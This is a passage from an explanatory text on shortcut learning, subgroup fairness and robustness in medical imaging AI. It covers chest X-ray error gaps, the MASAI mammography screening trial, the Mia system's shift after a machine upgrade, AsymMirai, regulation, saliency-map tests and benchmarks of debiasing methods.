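Comparing many networks is a better test of whether encoding an attribute matters for fairness than examining one. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes measuring how strongly each network encodes an attribute and checking whether this correlates with differences in error rates between groups. According to Achara, Triantafillou and their co-workers, the paper found that networks often encode age or sex, but that this does not always lead to unfair predictions.

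Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, extended this approach to chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. They found that the features of their diagnostic networks contained substantial information about age, sex and race, and they correlated the strength of this encoding with the gaps in error between groups. A correlation across networks is stronger evidence than a single network that both encodes these attributes and has unequal errors. It still does not establish that the encoding causes the gaps, since a change in training that strengthens encoding may also alter the network's errors in other ways.

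Yang and colleagues also found that corrections that reduced the gaps at one site often did not reduce them at another. The invented example of obvious and subtle diseases suggests one reason. Suppose developers make the network more sensitive for the group with a 25% miss rate, so that it misses only 7% of that group's obvious diseases and 31% of its subtle ones. It now misses 19% of each group. At another hospital, 30% of the sick patients in each group have a subtle disease. There the network still misses 19% of the uncorrected group but only 14% of the corrected one. Without the correction, it would have missed 19% of both.

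Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out other drawbacks of separate thresholds. The hospital has to know each patient's group, people do not always report their race consistently, and small groups have too few cases to set a threshold accurately. Equalising underdiagnosis can also widen the gap in overdiagnosis. When groups have different rates of disease, an imperfect network cannot equalise all three of underdiagnosis, overdiagnosis and the chance that an all-clear is wrong.

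### Errors in the diagnostic labels

These error rates are accurate only if the recorded diagnoses are correct. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that developers have checked such software for overall accuracy, but not separately for each patient group. Their study also counted uncertain findings as negative, so an image with only a suspected disease was labeled "no finding". If radiologists express doubt more often in reports on one group, that group's labels will contain more errors.

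Label errors can create an apparent gap in underdiagnosis between groups. Suppose a network misses 20% of sick patients and clears 80% of healthy ones in every group. If the labels for one group are correct, its measured underdiagnosis rate is 20%. If 10% of the patients labeled sick in another group are actually healthy, the measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, although the network is equally accurate on both groups.

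Label errors can also hide a difference between groups in how often a network misses disease. Doctors underdiagnose some groups; for example, they miss chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in White patients. Suppose doctors record 90% of the disease in one group and 75% in another, and a network misses 20% of the recorded cases and 70% of the unrecorded ones. The measured miss rate is 20% for both groups, because the calculation leaves out unrecorded cases. The true miss rates are 25% and 32.5%. A network trained on such labels also learns from sick patients whose images are labeled "no finding", so it may repeat the doctors' errors without using race.

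Resampling and comparing weights cannot correct wrong labels. Researchers would need either a diagnosis that does not depend on the original report, such as one from a later CT scan, or new readings by several radiologists who do not know the patient's race. Glocker and colleagues cite a study of knee X-rays that used patients' own reports of pain as the label. A network could predict the pain from the images, which offered a way to reduce previously unexplained racial disparities in pain.

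## Breast cancer screening with an opaque system

Breast cancer screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts, and recall those with suspicious images for further tests. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, whereas many patients who come for diagnosis because of a symptom or an earlier finding have the disease. Even a low rate of false positives in screening therefore means recalling more healthy women than women with cancer. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, false positives can cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary invasive procedures. Missed cancers can grow until they cause symptoms or are found at the next screening.

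Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 have cancer. A test that detects 80% of cancers and clears 98.5% of healthy women finds 64 cancers and recalls about 149 of the 9,920 healthy women, or 2.3 false positives per cancer found. If it cleared only 95% of healthy women, it would recall 496 of them, or 7.8 per cancer found. In a clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients had cancer, the original test would find 1,600 cancers and produce 120 false positives.

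### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared screening with and without AI at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found at screening.

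In the group without AI, two radiologists read every examination, as is standard in European programmes. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could also display marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the unmarked images. They were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They decided all other cases themselves, so the trial tested radiologists working with Transpara rather than Transpara alone.

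*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines data from both publications with the interval cancer counts from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

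| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives per cancer found | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives and 44% fewer readings. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had not shown a statistically significant difference in cancers found, and the researchers reported only that detection had not declined.

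The trial shows that interval cancers did not become much more common with AI-supported screening. It does not establish that they became rarer, although the news coverage suggests they did. Telegraph India reported a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% meets that criterion.

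It is also uncertain how many women benefited from having additional cancers found at screening. Counting interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the group without AI. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, so most of the difference of 65 is probably due to cancers in the group without AI that were still undiagnosed after two years. Some of the additional cancers found in the AI group would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would have been unnecessary. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue), which suggests that the additional cancers were not mainly harmless. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next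 screening round.

### Judging a system by its outcomes

Running this trial did not require knowing which features Transpara used. The argument for judging a system by outcomes alone is that screening aims to find cancers early without recalling too many healthy women, and a randomised trial measures this directly. Because chance decided which women had AI-supported screening, the two groups should have been similar in age, health, breast density and all other factors, even unrecorded ones. A difference in results too large to be chance must then come from the method of screening. If Transpara had relied on a feature that made it miss cancers or raise false alarms in these women, the harm should have appeared in the results, whatever the feature was.

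A trial can also avoid the kind of label errors found in the chest X-ray collections. MASAI confirmed cancers by examining tissue and followed women after a clear result, so a cancer that both Transpara and the radiologists missed would still count once it caused symptoms.

An explanation of the features can't replace this evidence. A network that uses only features doctors consider sensible might still miss too many cancers, while one that uses a pattern no doctor recognises might save lives. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism they only partly understand, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Radiologists can't fully describe how they recognise a tumour either, and screening programmes judge them by their results. If Sweden had rejected Transpara for being opaque, screening would have found 76 fewer cancers among the women in the AI group, and their radiologists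 would have done almost twice as many readings.

This argument is convincing for screening under the conditions of the trial, but it gives no reason to expect the same results under other conditions. All the mammograms in MASAI came from one type of machine, GE Healthcare's Senographe Pristina. Chest X-ray networks can recognise a hospital from traces of its equipment, and a mammography network might rely on similar traces. The trial could not reveal this, because the traces would be the same for every woman.

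Most of the 16 radiologists were also very experienced, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. According to Telegraph India, Kalyan Sivasailam, the head of an Indian radiology AI company, told the news agency PTI that the trial was strong evidence for a well-resourced programme with standardised equipment. He said an AI system in India would need testing on a much more varied mix of machines.

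### When the mammography machine changes

Scottish data show how much a change of equipment can matter. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial system made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 examinations that a regional screening service had performed between 2016 and 2019. Mia's developers had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines, including other machines by the Scottish service's manufacturer, but nobody had evaluated it on the model of machine used in Scotland. The test used stored images, so Mia's output did not affect any woman's care.

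Mia ranked the examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the threshold its maker had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. It would have produced about 60 false positives for each cancer the service had found. Surgical ink on harmless moles likewise led to many false positives at a fixed threshold despite a good AUC.

The company then calculated a new threshold from some of the Scottish data. With this threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% at first but later jumped to between 24% and 39%, although Mia itself had not changed. On each of four mammography machines, the jump coincided with a software upgrade to that machine. The machines were upgraded at different times, so a change in the patients or the season is an unlikely explanation. The first radiologist's recall rate showed no such jump, so the upgrade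 affected Mia much more than it affected a person.

With separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and detected 91.4% of the cancers the service had found. The first radiologist recalled 5.4% and detected 86.1%. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women who later had an interval cancer, so some of its additional recalls might have been useful.

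The jump shows that Mia's scores depended on how the machine processed the image, but not that Mia had learned a shortcut. It would have learned one if it treated traces of processing as evidence of cancer because the two occurred together in its training data. The upgrade might instead have changed contrast or fine texture so that healthy tissue looked more like a tumour. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by processing the same raw images with both versions of the machine's software and examining which changes raised the score.

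More recent work indicates that the problem is not limited to Mia. On 115,973 stored mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold needed recalibration.

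*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) tested 11 AI models and examined seven factors in how a mammogram is taken, including machine version, X-ray exposure and compression force. These factors affected the performance of both AI and radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much such settings vary across the UK, using images of a standard test object that hospitals already take for quality control.

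### False positives by race, age and breast density

A system's false-positive rate can also depend on who is screened. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran an algorithm authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on examinations of 4,855 women who remained free of breast cancer for two years. The examinations used digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. The algorithm produced a case score, for its confidence that the images showed cancer, and a risk score, for the chance of cancer within a year. Since none of the women had cancer, every score above the manufacturer's threshold was a false positive.

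| Group | Compared with | Score | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | White women | Case | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
| Asian women | White women | Case | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| Aged 71–80 | Aged 51–60 | Case | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) |
| Aged 41–50 | Aged 51–60 | Case | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) |
| Black women | White women | Risk | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) |
| Aged 61–70 | Aged 51–60 | Risk | 3.5 (2.4–5.1) |
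| Extremely dense breasts | Fatty breasts | Risk | 2.8 (1.3–5.8) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a false positive in two groups. The odds are the number of women who have a false positive divided by the number who do not. If 10% of White women had a false positive, their odds would be 10 to 90. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the odds for Black women would be 15 to 90, so about 14% of them would have a false positive.

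The results for risk scores are harder to interpret than those for case scores. Older women and women with dense breasts are more likely to develop cancer, so an accurate risk score should be higher for them on average, even though most never get the disease. But Nguyen and colleagues count every high score in a woman who stayed healthy as an error. A high case score in such a woman is more clearly an error, because there was no cancer to find.

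The analysis accounted for race, age and density together, so differences in age or density are unlikely to explain the whole gap between Black and White women. However, the gap does not show which features caused it, and a network can encode race without using it. Harmless lumps or calcium deposits might have been more common in one group, for example. The study included no women with cancer, so it can't show whether the algorithm missed more cancers in any group. It also came from a single institution. A high score does not always lead to a recall, since a radiologist can overrule it. Other systems may behave differently. The evaluation of Google's system in the NHS found no systematic differences between demographic groups.

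### An interpretable copy of an opaque model

Researchers can sometimes find out what an opaque network relies on by building a simpler one that uses only a suspected feature. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) did this in *AsymMirai* for Mirai, a network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Screening programmes could use such estimates to decide who needs additional tests. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which studied women whose mammograms looked clear but whom an AI had rated high-risk. Those who also had an MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. This shows the value of MRI for these women, but not that the AI selected them better than another method would have.

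Mirai takes four images, two of each breast from different angles. Donnelly and colleagues first tried it on public collections that had images of only one breast per woman, so they used mirror images for the other. Mirai rated every woman as low-risk. They then took complete examinations and replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai again predicted low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed medical attention. Mirai therefore seems to predict high risk only when the two breasts differ.

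AsymMirai uses only this difference. It passes the four images through the same kind of convolutional layers as Mirai and compares the resulting features at matching places in the left and right breasts. Its score is

risk = ½ × [max D₁(p) + max D₂(p)]

where D₁(p) and D₂(p) are the differences at place p from the first and second angles. A user can see the place with the largest difference as a box on the mammogram. Unlike an attribution map, which estimates what mattered after the fact, the box marks the area from which AsymMirai actually calculated its score. In Mirai, a transformer combines the features instead, and nobody can trace its output to a place in this way.

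Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on examinations from Emory University.

| Cancer within | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

AsymMirai did nearly as well as Mirai, and the two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7. This suggests that differences between the breasts are a major part of what Mirai uses. This feature makes medical sense, since radiologists also look for asymmetry.

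The similarity between the two models' scores does not show that Mirai uses only differences between the breasts. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in one model's scores unexplained by the other's, and Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain Mirai's decision when the two models disagree. AsymMirai also reuses the image features that Mirai learned, so their scores were likely to be somewhat similar anyway. The box shows where two breasts differ, but not whether the difference is in density, texture or something else. The mirrored images are more direct evidence, although no real woman has perfectly symmetrical breasts, and Mirai might respond oddly to these unfamiliar images.

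An asymmetry can also come from how the technician took the picture. AsymMirai gave one healthy woman a moderate risk because an implant was missing from one of the four images, and gave another a high risk when one breast was poorly positioned. Mirai correctly rated the first woman as low-risk but placed the second in the 84th percentile for risk. Mirai may also be misled by poor positioning, though one case can't confirm it. A radiologist using AsymMirai could see that the box was on a badly positioned area and disregard the score.

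Mirai predicted cancer within three years with an AUC of 0.77 for White patients and 0.69 for African American patients. AsymMirai, an interpretable model, did not narrow this gap, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.63. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the disparity to Mirai's training data, less than 4% of which came from African American patients, but they did not retrain the model to check.

### Monitoring after a change

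MASAI measured the average effect of one procedure, using version 1.7.0 of Transpara and one type of machine, on the women and radiologists of southwest Sweden. If any of these changes, the trial's results become a prediction that needs checking. A common change is a new software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model, apparently Transpara, on Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version was better at finding cancers that radiologists had already found, but the comparison does not show that it would catch more of those they missed.

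After a change to the AI or the machine, a programme can quickly check the distribution of scores, the recall rate and the number of false positives per cancer found, separately for each machine. It needs to watch for falls as well as rises. In a programme that works like MASAI, 10,000 examinations need about 11,000 readings, because a second radiologist reads the tenth that get the top score. If an upgrade raised the scores so that 30% got the top score, the programme would need 13,000 readings, and staff would notice. If only 3% got it, the programme would need 10,300. Staff might welcome the lighter workload, although 700 examinations would have lost their second reading.

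A rise in missed cancers takes much longer to detect. At the rates in MASAI, a service that screens 10,000 women would expect about 16 interval cancers over two years, but chance alone could produce anything from about 8 to 24, so a real increase of a quarter could not be distinguished from chance. Programmes therefore have to pool their results, or test each new AI version on stored mammograms from women whose later health they know. Stored images are less useful when the mammography machine changes, because they come from the old machine. In that case, the programme could go back to having two radiologists read every examination until it had enough new images to check the AI's scores.

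When the population changes, a system needs to be checked separately for each group. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested Mirai on Mexican women using the C-index, a measure similar to the AUC for predictions over time. The C-index was 0.63 on one manufacturer's machines and 0.55 on another's, but the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the difference may be due to chance. Even if a system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a population with half as much cancer will have about twice as many false positives per cancer found. England launched a trial in November 2026 that may provide evidence on a larger scale. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

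### Requirements in the United States and the European Union

Neither US nor EU law requires knowing which features a network has learned before approving it. The FDA reviews this kind of software before its maker can sell it. The US regulation for radiology software that detects and diagnoses suspicious findings requires test data that represent the intended patients, with enough cases from important subsets, including those defined by how the images were taken. It sets no minimum number of cases for any racial group. In 2024, Nguyen told The ASCO Post that the FDA does not require diverse data sets for validation (*Patient Characteristics May Impact Results of AI Algorithm Interpreted Screening Mammograms*).

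Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it tests them as the plan describes. Such a plan covers changes to the AI, but an upgrade to another company's mammography machine, like the one in Scotland, does not alter the AI product and need not lead to a new review.

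The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU law. Makers of high-risk systems will have to use representative data, allow for human oversight, test accuracy and robustness, and monitor performance after sale. Users must also be able to interpret the output well enough to use it properly, which doesn't require knowing the features behind it. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, makers must follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has required them to monitor their products after sale since 2021. Once the AI Act's duties apply, hospitals will also have to monitor high-risk systems in use and tell the maker about risks they find, which could include a sudden rise in patients recalled after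 a machine upgrade.

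## How well methods for finding and removing unintended features work

If recalls jump after a hospital upgrades its mammography machine, the hospital knows that something is wrong with its screening system. To repair the system, its developers also need to know which feature caused the jump. Experiments have shown that attribution maps, which many developers would try first, can look convincing and still be misleading.

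### Tests of attribution maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps from before and after. The maps changed, as they should, with some methods, including Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by their effect on the class score. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers were randomised. They mostly traced edges in the picture, which a simple edge detector can do without any training. A viewer could therefore take a neat outline of a bird as evidence that the network recognises birds by their shape, even when the network can no longer recognise anything.

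Passing this test does not prove much, since a method that drew fresh random noise each time would also pass. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a more practical test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a cue in the training images, such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on it. They then examined whether explanations revealed the cue to someone who did not know what to look for. Attribution maps did not reliably reveal it, and neither did explanations based on named concepts or lists of influential training images. Blur was especially hard to detect. The maps also sometimes falsely indicated that a network relied on a cue, so a developer could waste effort on a harmless feature as well as miss a harmful one.

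Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared saliency maps from seven methods with the areas radiologists had outlined as diseased. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven methods located disease significantly worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest below the benchmark when signs of disease were small or had complicated shapes, and it did better when the network was more confident.

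### Why a map that looks wrong may be faithful

A map may match a radiologist's outline poorly because it misrepresents the network or because the network used something other than the disease. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain, a faithful map should highlight the drain, and it would score badly against an outline of the collapsed lung.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers can make confident predictions from pixels that mean nothing to people, which they call overinterpretation. They removed as many pixels as they could from each picture while keeping the classifier confident. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, stayed confident with 95% of the pixels hidden, although people could not recognise the object from what remained. On ImageNet,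 pixels at the image's border could be enough. New networks trained on only the remaining pixels also did well on test images, so those pixels carried real statistical information about the benchmark and were not a quirk of one network.

A map that highlights a strip of sky at the edge of a photograph may therefore be correct, and a developer who rejects it because it looks like nonsense could discard a true warning. However, a network that can classify a picture from a few pixels may not rely on those pixels when it has the whole picture, and a picture with 95% of its pixels hidden is unlike anything in the training data. Editing only the suspected pixels, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag, is still the better check.

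### Tools that test a suspected attribute

OSCAR, the method by Achara and colleagues that compares how three networks rank the regions of an image, replaces the viewer's judgement with a statistic. Call the audited network T, the one that predicts the suspected attribute S, and the one trained on balanced data B. Two networks that look at chest X-rays will rank some regions alike simply because both look at chests. OSCAR therefore uses the partial correlation, which removes whatever B's ranking can explain:

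ρ(T, S | B) = [ρ(T, S) − ρ(T, B) × ρ(S, B)] ÷ √[(1 − ρ(T, B)²) × (1 − ρ(S, B)²)]

If T's ranking correlates at 0.7 with S's and 0.6 with B's, and S's correlates at 0.5 with B's, the result is 0.4 ÷ 0.69 = 0.58.

In one test of OSCAR, the researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 chest X-rays, all but 50 of which followed a planted link between effusion and sex. OSCAR's partial correlation was about 0.9 for a ResNet-50 and moved towards zero as they added images that broke the link. A probe predicted sex from the network's features about equally well throughout, with an AUC of 0.92 under the strongest link and 0.91 with balanced data. OSCAR thus detected a change that a probe for encoded information would have missed.

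The user must name the attribute and have labels for it, but does not need to know where it appears in the image. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in every image.

OSCAR combines its rankings over a whole dataset, so it can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) instead maps each image separately and groups the maps into recurring patterns. In chest X-rays, the patterns linked to sex lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while those linked to effusion lay on the lungs. The groups also helped to find errors. When the researchers ranked new images by the error rates of the patterns they resembled, the top fifth contained well over a fifth of the mistakes. This method also requires a known,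 labelled attribute. The researchers suggest finding candidates with other methods first and testing them one at a time.

Both tools can guide a repair without retraining, by weakening the network's features in regions linked to the attribute and strengthening them in regions linked to the task. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair after training on data that linked it to gender. Repair with OSCAR's maps raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. This is its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of hair colour and gender it classified least accurately. On chest X-rays, the same repair raised worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30%, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of a second network. Achara and colleagues suggest that the repair worked less well on X-rays because an effusion has no fixed position, so a single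 map cannot pick out the right region in every patient.

A more basic difficulty with using these tools for repair is that both need network B, which already does the task and learned from balanced data. In the grouping experiments, a transformer trained on the biased X-rays had a gap of 37 percentage points between its best and worst groups. One round of repair reduced the gap to 24 points and five rounds reduced it to 17, but the network trained on balanced data had a gap of only 10. A hospital with both networks would do better to use the one trained on balanced data. The tools are more useful for deciding whether an imbalance does any harm, because balancing a dataset often means discarding images.

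### Tools that start without a suspect

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding unintended features without labels for them. The method needs a trained network and a set of images with ordinary class labels. It first cuts the images the network assigned to a class into patches and breaks the network's responses to those patches into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts. For images the network misclassified, it then calculates how the network's internal responses would have to change to bring the answer closer to the correct label.

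Suppose a network recognises waterbirds partly by the water behind them. When it misses a waterbird on land, the correction tends to add the missing water concept. When it mistakes a landbird over a lake for a waterbird, the correction tends to remove the water concept. A concept's score is the average of two shares: the share of missed cases in which the correction switches the concept on, and the share of false alarms in which it switches the concept off, each minus the share in which the opposite happens. If the results are 60% and 70%, the score is 0.65, above the 0.55 at which the researchers treat a concept as suspect.

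On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the suspect concepts were mostly vegetation and open water. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but random suppression gave such variable results (45.4% ± 17.9) that the comparison is weak. On coloured digits, the repair lowered worst-group accuracy from 31% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the images used for the audit. Vitry and colleagues think colour and shape were too entangled in that network to remove one without the other.

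The method also relies on the user to judge whether a suspect concept is an unintended feature. One suspect concept for "blond" was long blond hair, which combines the intended feature, colour, with length, a cue to gender. The method needs enough errors in the audit images to analyse, so it cannot find a shortcut that works perfectly in the available data.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes SemanticLens, a tool that collects the image patches that most activate each unit of a network and passes them to a second network that relates images to words. Users can then search the units by meaning, for example for "ruler", or ask for a description of every unit, which doesn't require them to suspect a particular feature first. The researchers also compared a melanoma classifier's units with the features in the ABCDE rule, a checklist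 that dermatologists use, and looked for units that matched none of them. A unit with no medical meaning may have little influence on the diagnosis, so finding one doesn't show that the classifier relies on an unintended feature. The tool is also limited to what the second network can recognise, which may exclude a scanner's fine texture.

### The main repairs

Rebalancing the training data is the simplest repair. If 95% of 10,000 training images follow a link between a disease and the patient's sex, the two common combinations of sex and diagnosis may have 4,750 images each and the two rare ones 250 each. Developers can use each rare image 19 times, though the network may memorise it, or keep only 250 images of each combination and train on 1,000. Either way, sex no longer predicts the disease in the training data.

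Developers can instead leave the data alone and change what training tries to minimise. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced for deep networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of E[L(f(x; θ), y) | g]

where g is a group, such as women with the disease, and E[L | g] is the average loss within it. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on the common 95% of images and 2.0 on the rest, and a change to the network would make these 0.3 and 0.4. The overall average would rise from 0.195 to 0.305, so ordinary training would reject the change. The worst group's loss would fall from 2.0 to 0.4, so this method would accept it. Figures quoted by Vitry and colleagues put its worst-group accuracy at 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, far above their own label-free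 repair, although the Waterbirds result came from a larger network. It needs to know every training image's group. It also did not remove the effect of background when Achara and colleagues tried weighting the worst groups in bird segmentation.

A third family of repairs splits a network's internal features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and penalises any dependence between them. One measure of dependence is their mutual information:

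I(z₁; z₂) = Σ p(z₁, z₂) × log₂[p(z₁, z₂) ÷ (p(z₁) × p(z₂))]

The mutual information between two parts is 0 if knowing one gives no information about the other. For two yes-or-no features that are each present half the time, it is 1 bit if they always agree and 0.71 bits if they agree 95% of the time. When disease and sex match in 95% of the training images, features that represent both perfectly must therefore share 0.71 bits, so a penalty that forces mutual information to 0 makes the network worse at one of the two tasks on its training data. Rebalancing the images before applying the penalty avoids this problem.

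Distillation, the last of the main repairs, was originally a way to train a small network to copy a larger one. In the version by Boland and colleagues, the teacher is a specialist, fine-tuned on a small set of images chosen to be free of the unintended feature. The student learns from the full, biased dataset, with a penalty for predictions that differ from the teacher's. The penalty applies at the output and at intermediate layers, where small added classifiers make predictions. In its usual form, if the teacher gives a disease a probability of 70%, the penalty is 0.006 when the student gives it 75% and 0.78 when the student gives it 99%. The student therefore gains little by using an easy cue to make extremely confident predictions.

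Boland and colleagues applied the penalty throughout the network because they found that cues confined to one spot and cues spread over the whole image affect different layers. They report that the method consistently outperformed ordinary training and several other repairs on chest X-rays, skin lesions and synthetic brain scans, and in many cases performed comparably to training on unbiased data. The full dataset needs no labels for the unintended feature, but somebody has to choose the teacher's images, and they can exclude only features that they recognise or that careful selection happens to leave out.

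### A benchmark of feature separation

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing with four ways of separating features, using one toy dataset and two medical ones. The toy task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with stroke thickness as the confounder. The second task was to detect effusions in chest X-rays from CheXpert, with sex as the confounder. The third was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. The confounder in this task was a filter the researchers added that removes a narrow band of fine detail.

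In each training set, 95% of the images followed the planted link. The hardest test reversed the link, so 95% of its images showed combinations that were rare in training. The table gives the AUC on this reversed test. The last two columns, for the X-rays only, show how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the features meant for the disease (50% is chance) and how long training took.

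| Method | Digits | Effusion | Drusen | Sex recovered | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
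| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |

An adversarial classifier tries to predict the confounder from the network's features, while the network learns to make it fail. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Penalizing it hardly helped with effusions on its own, but was among the best methods after rebalancing, as expected from the penalty's conflict with the training data. That conflict can't fully explain the results, because the mutual-information method did well without rebalancing. However, that method took 501 minutes on the digits, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

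Maximum mean discrepancy did poorly. Müller and Berens think this may be because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed, but their formula suggests a simpler reason. The penalty compares the overall distribution of z₁ with that of z₂, so if the two were identical copies of the same feature, it would be close to zero even though each could be predicted perfectly from the other.

The researchers favour distance correlation with rebalancing for its accuracy and speed. It clearly outperformed rebalancing alone for drusen, but for effusions the AUCs were 0.85 and 0.84, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The effusion test was the only medical test with a natural confounder, sex, so it most resembles practice, and it gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method. With rebalancing alone, the network's disease features still contained more information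 about sex, but this barely lowered the AUC. The experiments on race in chest X-rays also showed that a network can encode an attribute without depending on it.

How much these methods help also depends on how strongly the unintended feature is linked to the label. On digits, no method helped much unless the link was stronger than 85%, but at 98% the best ones added 25 to 30 points of AUC. On chest X-rays, several methods helped at 70% to 85%. Links as strong as 95% occur in practice, as in the COVID-19 datasets whose positive and negative images came from separate sources.

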